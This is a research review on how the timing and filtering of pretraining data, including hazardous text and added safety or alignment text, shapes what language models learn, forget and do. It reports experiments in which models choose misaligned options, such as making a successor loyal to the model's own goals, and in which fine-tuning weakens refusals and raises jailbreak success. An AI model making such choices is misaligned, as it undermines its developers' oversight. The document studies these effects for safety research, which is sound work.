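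Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more specific details about Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal data, but deferred filtering for individual harms to future models. Because Beam's weights are public, Reflection can't control how others retrain it. Filtering has the clearest advantage over safeguards added later when developers lack this control.

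A company may filter more than it discloses, so these documents don't show that the developers leave weapons-related text in their data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computation they used to do it. To estimate the delay, outsiders would also need to know what share of the dangerous passages the filter caught and how many remained.

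## Does it matter when in training the data is shown?

Developers could also keep every passage in the data and change only when in training the model sees it. If a model builds later knowledge on what it learned first, early text should have a lasting influence. Text near the end should matter most if each gain fades as the model trains on other text. The experiments with invented facts favour the second view, since a model learned about as much from one exposure late in training as from one early on, and the gain then faded.

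### Facts last best when they come late but not last

If forgetting were the only factor, text shown late in training would have a large advantage, because the model would retain almost nothing of a fact that appeared only near the start of a long run. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which slows forgetting but also reduces how much the model learns from new text. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) separates these effects in a 4-billion-parameter model that learns to retrieve web pages from memory. Forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates over the steps after an exposure, not on the number of steps. Associations followed by 5,900 steps at very low rates lasted as well as ones learned later.

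In one comparison, two runs had almost the same total learning rate remaining after an exposure. The exposure raised the share of searches with the right top result by 6.2 percentage points when the learning rate was at 79% of its peak, but by 0.3 points when it was at 35%. Exposures at the very end of training, when the learning rate was 20% of its peak or less, taught the model almost nothing.

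The best position therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule. Some developers lower the rate gradually over most of the run, following a cosine curve, while others hold it steady and drop it sharply at the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, in early experiments, saving the target data for the end of a cosine schedule worked worse than spreading it evenly. With the second schedule, loss falls fastest at the end, so the paper places the target data there.

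Developers may be able to calculate in advance the best point in training to show particular data. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested finished models on the batches they had trained on and plotted the loss on each batch against when the model had trained on it. The lowest point of this curve shows which text the model retained best. They could predict the curve from the training algorithm's settings, and placing high-quality data at its low points improved models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curve could also indicate when in training a model would best retain hazardous text.

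Later training data also affects whether a model retains a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned one fact and then ten others. The model retained the first fact about 46% of the time when the later facts came as varied examples, but only about 8% of the time when they came as repeated statements. How the first fact was taught made little difference. In some cases the model could no longer answer questions about the first fact but still gave the original statement a raised probability.

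### Early text can have effects that tests miss

Early exposure can also protect knowledge from later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on a music dataset and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music data into pretraining.

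Once every model had been post-trained until it stopped improving, early exposure to music made almost no difference to how well the models predicted it. But after further training on chemistry, models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

Those models had also been trained on more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model was trained on the music data exactly once. Moving more of that data into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry training. The best split was between the two extremes.

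*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a similar benefit in models with one billion parameters. Mixing music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into pretraining and then fine-tuning on the same data took up to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to reach a given loss than fine-tuning alone. The models given the specialised data early were also trained on it many more times, in some cases 33 times during pretraining, so timing wasn't the only difference. Small specialised datasets worked better when introduced later in pretraining, and text about a particular weapon would usually be a small dataset too.

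Early data can affect skills as well as facts. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained models on an artificial task called STACK before, during or after language pretraining. Training on STACK before pretraining improved later question answering the most. Training on it during pretraining helped less, and training on it afterwards gave no improvement on average, even at the best learning rate tested. A skill learned early may help a model learn later material, whereas an isolated fact has little effect on what it learns next.

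Early data can also hinder later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks never fully recovered from the random labels, while wide ones became almost as accurate as networks that had started with correct labels. The narrow networks reused more of the same internal units for both tasks, which may explain why they recovered less.

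Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million to one billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, and mostly on English for the second. These models predicted English worse than models trained on English in both halves. This is weaker evidence about order, because the comparison models also saw more English in total. Harwani and Zheng think each half was long enough for the models to learn most of what they could, but that doesn't remove the difference. Replacing 30% of training steps throughout with English examples reduced the harm, though it also increased the amount of English.

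A model may even record when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six similar datasets in sequence. A linear probe could tell names learned early from those learned late about 90% of the time. Differences in loss or confidence did not seem to explain the probe's accuracy. The result comes from fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet give outsiders a way to date what a model learned in pretraining.

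### Safety text added to pretraining

Most direct tests of timing in AI safety move protective text instead of dangerous text. The ingredients come from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, who scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. Their changes to the data were:

- **Rephrasing:** a language model rewrote harmful documents to keep the facts and explain the harm. One example turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a parent's conversation with a child about racism.
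- **Refusals:** the most harmful documents became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.
- **Moral education:** the refusals became articles that explain the ethical reasons behind them.
- **Warning tags:** a special marker appeared at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to expect it there.

The tags also enable SafeBeam, a safety-guided form of text generation. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and calculates how likely the model is to produce the warning tag after each one. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then continues with the most likely of the rest.

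Maini and colleagues gave the models ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals even though the examples are harmless. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
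| Safest documents and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| All changes, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest documents made the models easier to attack, which fits the finding that models with little toxic text in pretraining were harder to steer away from producing it. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tags were in the pretraining data and about 30% of the time when they appeared only in the later instruction examples. This suggests that timing matters for the tags, but pretraining also supplied far more tagged text, so the comparison can't separate timing from quantity.

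In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety interventions began. Three models switched from only safe text to data with the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model on each test.

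| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model asked to continue harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised string of characters | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting the safety data partway through training was generally safest with ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam it was usually safest to start at the beginning, presumably because SafeBeam relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text. The last row is an exception, which surprised Sam and colleagues. Models that started the safety data at 0% or 20% were much more robust after the mathematics training than models that never used it.

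An earlier start also meant more safety data. The 0% model trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. This difference in quantity could explain why SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start, but not why models that started later did better under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general knowledge first.

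The difference between 20% and 60% is less certain. The error bars come from sampling repeatedly from the same models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated pretraining. Linear probes separated safe and harmful text best in the models with the earliest start, but those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so how clearly a model represents harm is an imperfect guide to how it behaves.

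### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Training data also contains a lot of text about AI systems, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in mid-training.

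One model's training data excluded most discussion of AI. Two others were trained on data that included about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and choose either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

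| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The large drop on the second set suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. Stories of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and none on the second set. In these tests, fairly weak models chose between two written options, and their choices may not predict what a capable model would do with real tools.

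The benefit persisted after ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

Adding the documents late in training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Some models were trained on them only in mid-training, and others only in an extra stage covering the last 1% of training. In base models, adding them late changed behaviour more than adding them throughout. After post-training, misalignment was 13.2% with good examples throughout and 15.2% with good examples only in the last stage, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. But the documents made up half of the text in that stage, compared with about 1% in the other runs, so their concentration may have mattered as much as their recency.

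The model that read bad examples throughout training was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier to correct, as it did with toxic language. But some models that read the bad examples late stayed more misaligned after post-training, so a late batch of harmful examples may be more dangerous than the same kind of text spread through training.

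Training on text about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, although the good behavior survived harmless fine-tuning. One possible reason for the difference is that good examples leave the model's representations of harmful characters in place.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found a similar weakness. It mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter of values, then fine-tuned it on cases where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same action. The mid-training made the model favour the charter when the two later conflicted. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit reversed this effect.

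### The same values taught early or late

In the cleanest comparison of timing, early text had a larger advantage than Tice and colleagues found. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In these comments, an assistant reflects on the document in light of a written constitution. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage. Both trained on the same words, although the second saw the annotated documents again as context. All the models then received identical post-training.

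The early model followed the constitution better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike those in its training. In one dilemma, an AI must decide whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The late comments hardly changed these choices, but they made the model at least as resistant as the early model to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

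Early comments had a greater advantage in the larger experiment. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model made about 4 percentage points fewer risky choices than the late one. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. A developer who ran only the smaller experiment could have concluded that timing barely mattered. But two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and parameters and training length changed together.

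Tice and colleagues found late training nearly sufficient in even larger models, so size doesn't explain their result. Their documents described AI systems in situations close to the test questions, while Minder and colleagues tested whether their comments influenced choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Late examples may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a familiar kind of situation, while values may need to appear in many contexts before the model applies them to new ones. Nobody has tested this by giving both kinds of text to the same model.

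The early values affected risky choices only when the post-training answers resembled the comments from pretraining. Further training on chemistry then weakened the values in every model, though the early ones remained stronger. It also raised the success rate of direct jailbreaks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, regardless of timing. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

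### Would it help to hold dangerous text back until the end?

None of these experiments varied when hazardous text appeared in training. Together with the work on counts and shares, though, they suggest that showing the text later would delay the knowledge, because a model can't learn most specific facts before they appear. It would probably also leave the finished model with stronger knowledge, because the model would have less time to forget it.

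Saving the text for late in training would also concentrate it. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages about a nerve agent in 10 trillion tokens, one passage appears every 10 billion tokens on average. If the developer saves them all for the last tenth of training, one appears every billion tokens during that period. The table compares these rates with the earlier rough estimates of the lowest frequency from which models can learn.

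| Model size | Lowest learnable frequency | Passages spread evenly | Passages in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | one every 1 to 2 billion tokens | too rare | borderline or learnable |
| 7 billion | one every 8 to 17 billion | borderline | learnable |
| 70 billion | one every 120 to 240 billion | learnable | learnable |

Moving the passages might therefore teach a small or medium-sized model a fact it would otherwise have missed. The estimates assume long training on a constant mixture, so they are even less certain for a short final stage. Still, late text has less time to be forgotten and can make up a larger share of the data, and mid-training often combines these advantages with a high learning rate. Tice and colleagues, for example, raised the rate again at the start of mid-training. Late additions can also change behaviour quickly, as when Olmo 3's sycophancy rose sharply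 after instruction data was added in mid-training.

A developer could avoid this by placing the passages in the last few training steps, when the learning rate is close to zero and the model would learn little from them. Deleting the passages would be simpler and safer.

Putting dangerous text at the very beginning of training could be a mistake for open-weight models, even though a model would forget much of it. Feng and colleagues found that early exposure can have no visible effect until further training, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* suggests that it also makes later fine-tuning on the same subject more effective. A model could fail every test of dangerous knowledge at release and still be easier to retrain on that subject than one that had never seen the text. Researchers would have to fine-tune both kinds of model on the subject to find out.

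Delaying dangerous text is useful mainly if the developer stops training one copy of the model before it reaches that text. The developer could release that copy openly and continue training a second copy for approved biologists or chemists. This requires a filter as accurate as the one needed for deletion, because the public model will be trained on any passages the filter misses. But it would keep the knowledge available for legitimate research, and the developer would know which checkpoints to test to compare the model before and after it trains on the dangerous text.
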